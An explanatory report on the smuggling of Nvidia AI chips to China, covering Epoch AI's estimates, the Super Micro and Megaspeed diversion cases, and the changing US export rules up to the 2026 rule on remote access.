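The discounts close most of the gap between 900,000 and 530,000. The rest probably comes from the shape of the ranges, since Epoch runs a Monte Carlo simulation rather than multiplying the middle values. A computer draws a random value for every uncertain input, calculates the total and repeats this many times. One draw might put 60% of the Super Micro servers and 30% of the missing Megaspeed chips in China, with reporting 85% accurate and a detection rate of 15%, for a total of about 840,000. The spread of all the totals gives the diversion estimate a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, close to the bottom and top of the table's right-hand column.

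### The resale market and the blend

Because trading the banned chips is legal inside China, sellers advertise and reporters can count them. A Wall Street Journal investigation found more than 70 distributors in 2024. Epoch assumes between 38 and 150 sellers for that year and between 20 and 200 for 2025, when the press reported less about their numbers. It generally assumes each seller moves between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then scales the result up because it thinks sellers handle only about 82% of the trade, while some buyers arrange their own imports.

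For 2024, taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives a rough estimate of about 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips. Dividing by 0.82 raises this to about 146,000. The simulation gives a higher figure because a few very large sellers raise the average. Over both years, the median estimate from the resale evidence is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

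Epoch combines the two estimates by averaging their simulated draws, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is nevertheless closer to the resale figure, because both estimates have a long upper tail. For example, two estimates that are each equally likely to be 200,000, 500,000 or 1.6 million both have a median of 500,000. But the nine possible averages of one draw from each have a median of 900,000, because a high draw raises the average more than a low draw reduces it.

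Averaging also narrows the 90% interval, to between 290,000 and 1.6 million. That narrowing is justified only if the two estimates have independent errors, but they share some evidence. Five of the 12 cases appear in both estimates, and Epoch says it can't tell how many of the chips the Financial Times saw on sale belong to the Super Micro case. The published interval is therefore probably too narrow.

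### How the other estimates compare

The earliest of the three estimates comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Grunewald and Fist simulated two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy modest quantities from resellers in third countries, and the total depends on how many sellers there are and how much each sells. In the second, one to ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and send 40% to 99% of them to China.

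Grunewald and Fist gave a 75% chance that only the reseller route mattered in 2024, a 20% chance that both the reseller and cloud routes mattered, and a 5% chance that their whole framework was wrong. The Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations involve purchases on the scale of the cloud route. If the allegations are true, either the cloud route grew quickly in 2025 or the 20% estimate was too low.

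An October 2023 forecast by the same authors gave even odds that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024, assuming a concerted effort. Their later median estimate was 11 times as high. Smuggling may have grown much faster than they expected, but the gap also shows how much such models depend on what the press has uncovered.

ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025. Its median estimate was 240,000 H100e until the Super Micro indictment became public, which raised it by 30% to 312,000. The table gives each median in H100e, with the 90% interval in brackets.

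| | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, converted by Epoch | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, taken from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch's yearly medians add up to 639,000, which differs from its median for the total because the medians of skewed estimates do not sum exactly. The two figures for CNAS differ because ChinaTalk counts every chip smuggled in 2024 as equal to an H100, while about a third of the chips in the CNAS model are older A100s. For 2025, Epoch's estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch assumes more Blackwells.

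The intervals overlap a great deal, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk uses the CNAS result for 2024 and Epoch uses the CNAS range for the number of sellers.

Customs records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Smuggling could explain the gap, because smugglers have a strong reason to mislabel chips leaving Malaysia, while importers have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. At the prices in Epoch's cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 140,000 to 180,000 H100e. Trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons, and some of the servers may have been lawful. But if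 most of the gap is smuggling, the Malaysian route alone accounts for about half of Epoch's lower bound.

Later news points to both lower and higher estimates. Grunewald (2026) writes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia now says it has identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, though Nvidia has not said how many it found. Dropping Megaspeed from the database would lower the discounted calculation above from about 610,000 H100e to 435,000. Grunewald also cites a report that one intermediary helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is about 50% more than the 157,000 chips in Epoch's entire database, but nobody outside the trade knows how much the two overlap.

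### Did the ban cause the rise?

Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips triples from 159,000 H100 equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, the year of the H20 ban. Epoch attributes the growth partly to changes in export controls, and ChinaTalk agrees that the ban gave Chinese firms a stronger reason to smuggle. This is plausible because companies that could no longer buy H20s for inference had to find computing power elsewhere.

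Epoch's estimates cannot be used to test whether the ban increased smuggling. For April to July 2025, Epoch raised the largest plausible sales per seller from about 12,000 chips a year to 40,000 to account for the Anhui company, whose 6,500 chips in two months would be 39,000 a year. Some of the estimated increase during the ban therefore results from this assumption. The quarterly figures have the same limitation, because Epoch spreads the 2024 total across the year according to Nvidia's production of H100s and divides 2025 at the dates of the ban.

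Newer chips also explain much of the rise in smuggled computing power. Epoch's median estimate of the number of smuggled chips grows by only two-thirds, from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025. If the 2025 chips had been no more powerful than those of 2024, the 2025 total would have been about 263,000 H100e. By this rough estimate, about a third of the increase in computing power came from more chips and two-thirds from better ones. Nvidia began shipping Blackwells in quantity in early 2025 and would have done so even without the ban.

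The H20 ban did not change the law on the smuggled chips, because US rules barred the export of B200s, H100s and H200s to China before April 2025. Allen told Congress that large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024, more than a year before the ban.

Hardware imports into Southeast Asia also began rising too early for the ban to be the cause. Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). About $3.7 billion of that arrived before April. Much of it may have been lawful, since technology companies were building data centres across Malaysia, as TrendForce (2025) reported that July. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* suggests that buyers wanted their hardware before a worldwide American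 chip rule that was due to take effect in May.

The best evidence for a causal effect comes from July, when the lifting of the American restrictions appeared to reduce demand for black-market chips, according to Epoch AI. The arrival of newer chips would not explain a fall in demand. Epoch says it is unclear whether black-market sales recovered when H20 sales did not resume. Swarajya reports that the Anhui seller was founded in February 2025 amid talk of coming H20 restrictions, and this timing suggests that traders expected to profit from the ban. But Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in the same week of July as the H20 reversal, and the permits alone may have deterred some smugglers. They did not end the trade. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a seizure in October 2026 that officials linked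 to a syndicate behind five attempts.

The ban probably pushed some buyers towards smugglers, but it is unlikely to account for most of the growth in smuggling in 2025. The speed of the ban probably mattered even less. Smugglers took advantage of weak checks on chips sold to Southeast Asia, and a few months' notice of the ban would not have strengthened those checks. It would mainly have given Chinese companies time to stock up on H20s.

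### Smuggled chips and lost H20 sales

Before the ban, China legally bought H20s with the computing power of about 220,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) for almost $18 billion. Epoch's median estimate of the computing power smuggled through 2025 is three times as large, so smuggling probably supplied far more than the H20, Nvidia's main legal product for China. But the figures for 2024 alone are close. Nvidia reportedly shipped about 1 million H20s that year, or 150,000 H100e, and Epoch estimates that 159,000 H100e were smuggled.

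Whether the ban increased China's total supply depends on what buyers would otherwise have bought. If China bought 1.5 million H20s in all and 1 million of them in 2024, it bought about 500,000 in the first months of 2025, or 75,000 H100e. Buyers may have stockpiled some of these because of the rumours. If that pace had continued, a three-month ban would have reduced China's legal supply by about 75,000 H100e. For total supply to rise, the ban alone would have had to increase smuggling by more than that. Epoch's median estimate for 2025 works out to 120,000 H100e smuggled in an average quarter, so the ban would have had to cause more than half of an average quarter's smuggling. Nothing in the evidence suggests an effect that large.

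H100e also understates what the ban took away, because it ignores the H20's fast memory. A company running a chatbot would need many smuggled chips to replace 500,000 H20s, and Nvidia would not provide support if the smuggled chips failed.

The B200 is much better than the H20 for training new models, with about 17 times the computing power. A Chinese company that responded to the ban by buying smuggled B200s may have ended up with fewer chips, but those were the chips the United States had most wanted to keep out of China.

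## The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases: diversion through Southeast Asia

The two largest alleged smuggling cases in Epoch AI's database both run through Southeast Asia. They involve staff at the Californian server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. On 8 December 2026 American prosecutors linked the cases by charging a Chinese businessman who, they allege, worked with a Super Micro co-founder to supply Megaspeed and its customers in China. One broker has pleaded guilty. The other defendants have yet to stand trial, and prosecutors have charged neither company.

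### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people with conspiring to send Nvidia-equipped servers to China without a licence. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and director of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the scheme depended on an unnamed buyer in Southeast Asia, "Company-1". Liaw and Chang allegedly directed Company-1's executives to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro delivered them through Taiwan, and Company-1 sent them on to China.

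In March, prosecutors gave two separate amounts in what the press often calls a $2.5 billion smuggling case. They said Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and they expressly alleged that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China, all between late April and mid-May 2025. Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) finds the same distinction in the indictment itself. The December indictment apparently goes further. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) describes it as alleging a scheme to divert more than $2.5 billion worth of servers.

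The number of replica servers in the case suggests that the true figure is well above $510 million. Prosecutors say the defendants set up thousands of non-working replicas to stand in for servers that had already left. At $489,000 each, the price the Anhui dealer charged for smuggled B200 racks, $510 million would buy only about 1,000 servers. Super Micro presumably charged less, so the number of servers may be higher, but hiding the loss of 1,000 would not require thousands of replicas. However, in the same announcement, the head of the FBI's New York office spoke only of "hundreds of servers".

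Super Micro had its own checks. Its staff had to approve the allocation of servers to Company-1, and the defendants allegedly gave them false records naming Company-1 as the end user. In August 2025 Super Micro audited a warehouse where Company-1 was supposed to keep its purchases, and prosecutors say the auditors found replicas there. The defendants allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for a later inspection by the US Commerce Department. In the announcement, prosecutors describe this as an attempt to pass the inspection and do not claim that it worked.

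In each case the people checking relied on what the buyer chose to show them. The audit also came about three months after the $510 million worth of servers had gone. It could have come sooner, because Nvidia had already asked Super Micro and Dell to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers, according to a December 2024 report cited by Fortune (2025). An earlier visit might have found the same replicas, but it would at least have come before the largest known shipments.

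Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea is much better evidence than an indictment that the scheme existed, but it doesn't prove what Liaw did. Liaw denies the charges and pleaded not guilty in April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Ron Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Chang is a fugitive.

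Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" for bypassing its compliance process. It began an internal investigation, and in May it disclosed a second subpoena from the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Fortune (2026).

### The link to Megaspeed

The new defendant is Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen who owns several companies. The Justice Department says one of them develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers, coordinated their shipment to China and used his companies to hide who the orders were for. Scribner (2026) reported in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* that the customers allegedly included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. Shao is also a fugitive, and no lawyer has spoken for him publicly.

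Super Micro's compliance staff put a hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025, and Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass their checks. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), prosecutors allege that Liaw then asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company and told him that the real buyer was Megaspeed. In July, a month after Nvidia had barred sales to Megaspeed, Liaw allegedly urged Shao by text message to order another 256 quickly. If this is true, the compliance staff had flagged the right customer, but one of Super Micro's most senior people bypassed them.

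Megaspeed is probably not Company-1, because it was already on hold when Company-1's servers allegedly went to China in April and May 2025. The two cases may still overlap, and Epoch AI counts them separately, so its total for known cases would count any shared server twice. The error from the Japanese order would be small, because 1,000 servers with eight chips each hold about 8,000 chips, compared with the 50,000 that Epoch treats as missing from Megaspeed.

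### Megaspeed's purchases and the missing chips

According to Tom's Hardware, Megaspeed emerged in 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state-backed investors, set up a unit in Singapore. By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors worth $4.6 billion, more than half of them Blackwells. The count comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records in a Bloomberg investigation relayed by Crypto News Navigator.

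Buying these chips for use in Malaysia was not in itself an offence, though a company with a Chinese parent would have needed a licence. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade, found that Megaspeed had a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China, but this is not enough to show that it needed a licence. Nvidia has denied that Megaspeed had Chinese ties.

Having Chinese customers does not show that Megaspeed smuggled anything, either. It rents capacity at many of its Southeast Asian sites to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and a spokesperson called its services permitted cloud activity. The criminal allegation is that servers went to China, whereas the rented chips stay in Malaysia or Indonesia, where an inspector can in principle count them. BIS has since introduced a new licence requirement for Southeast Asia.

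Tom's Hardware noted that suspicion grew because Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its declared data centres seemed able to hold. Nvidia's first audit found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips. But Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be.

Nvidia may have been checking an incomplete list. It gave American officials a count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through server makers, and Bloomberg found that count 50,000 short, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The shortfall matches the number of chips the audit did not find. If an auditor worked from a list of 86,000 chips and found them all, they would report none missing, even if Megaspeed had bought more.

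In December 2025 Nvidia said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware, without giving a number. It now says it has identified "substantially all" of Megaspeed's chips. That would be strong evidence against large-scale diversion if someone else could confirm it. But Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, and two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on this.

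Chips missing from an audit may be in China, but they may also be in storage until a data centre is ready, or with another buyer in the region. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to carry out a full inventory. Even a complete inventory would not clear the company of the new allegations, because prosecutors describe servers ordered through other companies, and those servers would never have appeared among Megaspeed's declared imports. Megaspeed says it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and follows American export rules.

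Accounts also differ on when the supply stopped. Nvidia says it stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 and has not resumed. But Malaysian customs data, reported by Bloomberg and cited by Stanciuc, record at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, arriving for Megaspeed that November. Nvidia says the Commerce Department has allowed it to send parts and replacements, but the November chips equal about 13% of Megaspeed's earlier total and are unlikely to be spares. They may have come from server makers with stock or earlier orders, which could have kept supplying Megaspeed after Nvidia stopped its own sales.

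### The investigations

Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) summarises official statements from Washington and Singapore. The sequence below draws on those statements, the trade records and the indictment.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The US Commerce Department opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs begin investigating Megaspeed and other companies; Super Micro blocks it |
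| May 2025 | The Commerce Department asks Nvidia for its sales records |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; officials inspect the company in Singapore |
| November 2025 | Megaspeed imports the GB300 chips into Malaysia |
| February 2026 | Singapore's police find insufficient evidence that its former chief executive committed an offence |
| November 2026 | Washington confirms that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation |
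| December 2026 | Prosecutors charge Shao but not Megaspeed |

CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) adds that local law enforcement took part in the June 2025 inspection. Unlike the Americans, Singapore's police were investigating suspected false declarations about servers that had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and whether the servers had then gone elsewhere. They did not find enough evidence against the former chief executive, but they warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role and barred her from returning.

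In a separate server case, Singapore's law minister, K. Shanmugam, said in 2025 that the fraud investigation was independent of American export controls. This affects what prosecutors have to prove, because lying to a supplier about who will use a server can be fraud in Singapore whether or not American law restricts the chip inside. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case* that by July 2026 the authorities had added fraud and money-laundering charges against four people in a case over servers that may have held controlled Nvidia chips, and had charged four companies.

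Malaysia has reported less progress so far. Its police opened an investigation in April 2025 into American claims that smugglers were using the country as a transit point, according to AsiaOne's *A secret transit hub for Nvidia AI chips?* (2026). When reporters asked 19 months later whether the police had found evidence, the home minister declined to say, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026). By then, about a year after the large GB300 imports, the trade ministry was working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed's local unit, SpeedMatrix, had re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026).

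Other cases suggest the trade does not depend on these two networks. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 allegedly smuggled servers. American officials say they have charged 17 people in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

### Small purchases and military users

C4ADS instead looked for restricted chips that had reached particular buyers, using Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company ownership data. In the government records, it found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the institutions had ties to the government and the defence industry. In the trade data, it found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about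 $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

These quantities are small compared with the 280,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in during 2025. At eight chips a server, 56 chips would fill seven servers. The universities paid about $30,000 a chip, and at that price the 50 shipments contained about 440 chips, or roughly one server each.

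The purchases show that institutions with defence ties can still get restricted chips, and that some felt safe enough to record the purchases in government documents. This doesn't prove that anyone used the chips for weapons work, since universities that do military research also teach students and run civilian projects. But a few servers are enough for many engineering simulations or for running a modest AI model, though not for training a leading one. Even this small trade is therefore a failure for a government that mainly wants to keep chips out of weapons research.

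The findings are weak evidence of how much smuggling there is or what share goes to the military. C4ADS believes its counts almost certainly understate the trade, since it covered only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named, but the size of the undercount is unknown. The sample also leaves out most commercial buyers, because private companies do not normally publish their purchases in government records. Secret military units are unlikely to publish theirs either. Defence-linked buyers' share of the 56 chips could therefore be higher or lower than their share of all smuggled chips.

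If prosecutors prove the Shao indictment, it would be more serious evidence of military access, because it involves far larger orders and a customer with alleged military ties. Determining how much the Chinese military gained would still require evidence of what the conglomerate did with the servers.

### What Nvidia told the Senate

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, five days before prosecutors announced the new charges. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for industry and government to share information. He said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, or would divert them, to China. He said he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so, and promised to "get to the bottom of this".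 The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that he broke the law.

Huang was describing what Nvidia believed, so his statement does not settle whether its chips reached China. A seller's belief also depends on how carefully it checks, and a seller with billions of dollars of orders at stake has a reason not to check too carefully. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of spending years raising profits at the expense of national security. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies like Nvidia could be trusted with such technology without permanent oversight. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes both opening statements. Scott also grouped remote access with smuggling as a way to "evade or outright violate" the controls, although much of the remote access was rented lawfully.

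Huang is right that Nvidia has limited knowledge of where its chips go. It sells them to companies such as Super Micro and Dell, which build the servers and sell them on, sometimes through further intermediaries. The 50,000-chip error in its Megaspeed count suggests it did not know how much one of the region's largest buyers had bought. But reporters found the discrepancy using customs records compiled by a commercial data company, and Nvidia and BIS could have bought the same records. Finding out what happened to a server inside a warehouse is much harder, and for that a company needs help from governments with the power to enter and search.

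Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice-president of global intelligence, set up a board committee on export controls, and introduced tracking software. In December it delayed its quarterly financial report while it examined possible export violations.

### Haste, weak enforcement or the seller's incentives

Haste explains little in either case. The United States had barred exports of chips of this class to China since October 2022, more than a year before the first purchases by Company-1 that prosecutors mention. Super Micro had used some of that time to build a compliance process good enough to reject Megaspeed.

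The sudden H20 ban may have contributed to the $510 million in shipments, which began about two weeks later, by raising demand for smuggled servers. But the shipments also ended around the date in May when a worldwide chip rule, published months earlier, was due to take effect. Buyers may have been rushing to beat that deadline, in which case advance notice was the cause. Prosecutors say only that the scheme grew more brazen over time. It had begun in 2024, before either event.

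The seller's incentives best explain the Super Micro case. Prosecutors say the defendants acted to increase sales and revenue, and a senior executive who wants a sale can do a lot to get around the staff who are supposed to block it. The company says rogue individuals defeated its checks, and it puts all the blame on them. But Super Micro received the revenue from Company-1, about $2.5 billion over two years. The trial may help show whether others at Super Micro had reason to be suspicious. Better inspections would also have helped, particularly if inspectors had tested whether the servers worked.

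If the allegations are true, slow enforcement matters more in Megaspeed's case. The Commerce Department was suspicious in 2024 but did not request Nvidia's sales records until May 2025. Nvidia says it asked the government whether it had to stop supplying Megaspeed and was told no. Investigators may have had good reasons to wait, since an early public move can warn suspects. Singapore's police also did not find enough evidence to charge the former chief executive after a year of work. But BIS does not need a criminal conviction to put a company on the Entity List. It could have listed Megaspeed within days in the summer of 2025, and server makers would then have needed a licence to supply the GB300 chips that arrived in November.

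## The worldwide chip rule of 2025, its withdrawal and its replacement

Putting Megaspeed on the Entity List would have stopped sales to one company, but its customers could have turned to another. BIS had already addressed this problem in a January 2025 rule, which extended chip licensing to most of the world so that a buyer would gain little by moving from one country to another. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before firms had to comply, and took 18 months to issue a replacement.

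### Caps, vetted operators and model weights

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, came out a week before President Biden left office. It divided the world into three groups, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains. Advanced AI chips could go to 18 allies and partners, such as Japan and Germany, without a licence. Officials would still presume denial for countries under an American arms embargo, including China. For every other country, they would presume approval until chip exports to that country reached its allocation, and refuse applications after that. For most of these countries, the allocation was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

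Small orders did not need a licence, and neither did sales to data-centre operators that BIS had approved in advance. BIS had introduced these approvals in October 2024. Once it had vetted a foreign data centre, exporters could ship there without applying each time, provided the host government gave assurances that the technology would be "safe and secure", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The Diffusion Rule offered two versions of this approval. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could apply for "universal" status, which let them build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries. Companies from any country not under embargo could apply for "national" status, which covered only specified locations.

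Approved operators had to meet security standards and accept limits on where they put their chips. According to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces American trade regulations, a universal operator based in the favoured group could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside that group. Universal operators also had to notify BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries under their approval or building in a new country. BIS would then have known where the chips were after the sale, which it does not learn from an ordinary export licence.

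The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the chips or money needed to train it, so chip controls are much less effective if the weights leak. For a broad set of countries, BIS required authorisation to export the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could still send weights abroad, except to embargoed countries. The control did not apply to models whose weights anyone could download, or to closed models weaker than the best downloadable model.

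### Who objected, and why supporters wanted a worldwide rule

Both industry and American partners and allies protested, according to Morrison Foerster. Nvidia said the rule would weaken American competitiveness. The European Commission objected to limits on some EU members but not others; France and Germany were among the 18, but Poland was not. A country-wide cap also penalises honest buyers, because a university in Warsaw would have drawn on the same allocation as a reseller planning to send chips to Shenzhen.

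Supporters replied that under a narrower rule, smugglers can switch countries. If exports to Malaysia need a licence and exports to its neighbour do not, a shell company can order from the neighbour. A worldwide requirement closes that route. A cap also limits the damage when checks fail, because a reseller who deceives everyone still cannot obtain more than the country's allocation.

The size of the Southeast Asian trade partly supports this reply. Megaspeed alone imported more computing power into Malaysia and Indonesia than the two countries' combined allocations of about 100,000 H100s. To buy that much, the company would have needed BIS to approve it as an operator, and BIS would have looked at its owners. But the exception for small orders would have let smugglers keep buying modest quantities through shell companies, as long as each company stayed under the limit.

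### Withdrawal without a replacement

Firms had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and the comment period closed the same day, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The security standards for approved operators were due in January 2026. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but it had not decided what the replacement would contain.

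The planned limit gave buyers a reason to hurry, which may partly explain the surge in Malaysia's imports that spring. Once the rule's withdrawal was announced, a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could keep buying chips without a cap or licence, as it had before January.

BIS did not repeal the rule, which would have required a formal amendment. The conditions for approved operators were still in the regulations when CustomsMobile checked in August 2026, 15 months after BIS said it would not enforce the rule. Exporters therefore had to work out which parts of the published regulations still applied.

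### Chinese-owned buyers outside China

The most serious doubt was about a requirement from the previous round of controls. Since 17 November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or with an ultimate parent there, wherever the company was located.

For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into another section of the regulations and made it part of the new worldwide licence. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide licence, some exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied.

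BIS answered in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), a short notice issued on Sunday 31 May. BIS explained that the requirement still applied because it predated the Diffusion Rule, and that the promise not to enforce covered only sales to other buyers. Operators of genuine data centres could keep using the chips they already had.

Two days earlier, an anonymous memo entitled "The floodgates have quietly opened" had begun to circulate in Washington. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Trump administration officials then argued among themselves over whether their own policy had left Chinese-owned companies free to buy. BIS maintained that it had enforced the requirement continuously since 2023. Tech Times says the gap, if there was one, lasted nearly 18 months, but the guidance came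 only about twelve and a half months after the May 2025 announcement.

BIS has the better legal argument, because the requirement never left the regulations and the agency had promised only to ignore the Diffusion Rule's new obligations. In practice, though, a licence requirement does little to stop a sale if the seller believes the government has suspended it. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) says the rollback created uncertainty in the trade about whether the older control had lapsed, and BIS acknowledged in the guidance that it had received questions.

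Nobody has shown how many such sales took place. Tech Times reports that Chinese technology companies set up subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere that obtained advanced chips, but it names no company and gives no quantity. Crowell & Moring advised firms to consider whether to report past violations, but lawyers routinely give that advice after such a clarification.

### How renting came under the controls

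A Chinese company could also avoid the question of ownership by renting computing power. BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

BIS gave that opinion long before anyone trained large AI models on rented chips, and it did not change its position in any chip rule from 2022 to 2025. The House has passed a bill, introduced by Representative Michael Lawler in 2025, that would extend export controls to remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

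BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later. Under the rule, anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule does not declare that renting computing power is itself an export. Officials decide applications case by case, with no published presumption of denial.

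The condition also applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and a year later starts renting most of them to a Chinese company, the change of use can itself require a licence. This is true even if the chips have a new owner who had no part in the original purchase. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries must also investigate who owns or controls their customers. Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that a shop or social network shows its users, are exempt if the computing serves no other purpose and the operator files reports.

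Existing data centres have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain the licence they need to keep serving such customers above the threshold. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This is a considerable threat to a business that must regularly buy new chips to stay competitive, though the United States could never make it against a smuggler in Shenzhen.

BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticised the Commerce Department for acting late against Megaspeed. BIS must answer exporters' questions about a rule it did not draft,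 though the authorship does not make the rule itself worse.

The comment period closes on 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip prior notice and comment, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). BIS could in principle use the comments to correct mistakes before the deadline for existing data centres, but it would have only four weeks.

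Operators still had some informal warning. *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reported on 31 August that Washington was considering limits on remote use, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* appeared shortly before the release. Buyers had used a similar leak in 2024 to stockpile memory. Companies cannot stockpile rented computing time, but they can bring forward a training run and keep the finished model, and operators can import chips early.

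### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

The rule counts computing power as significant above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is 95 servers of eight chips each. If a B200 counts as 2.5 H100s, as in Epoch AI's estimates, about 300 B200s would reach the same total.

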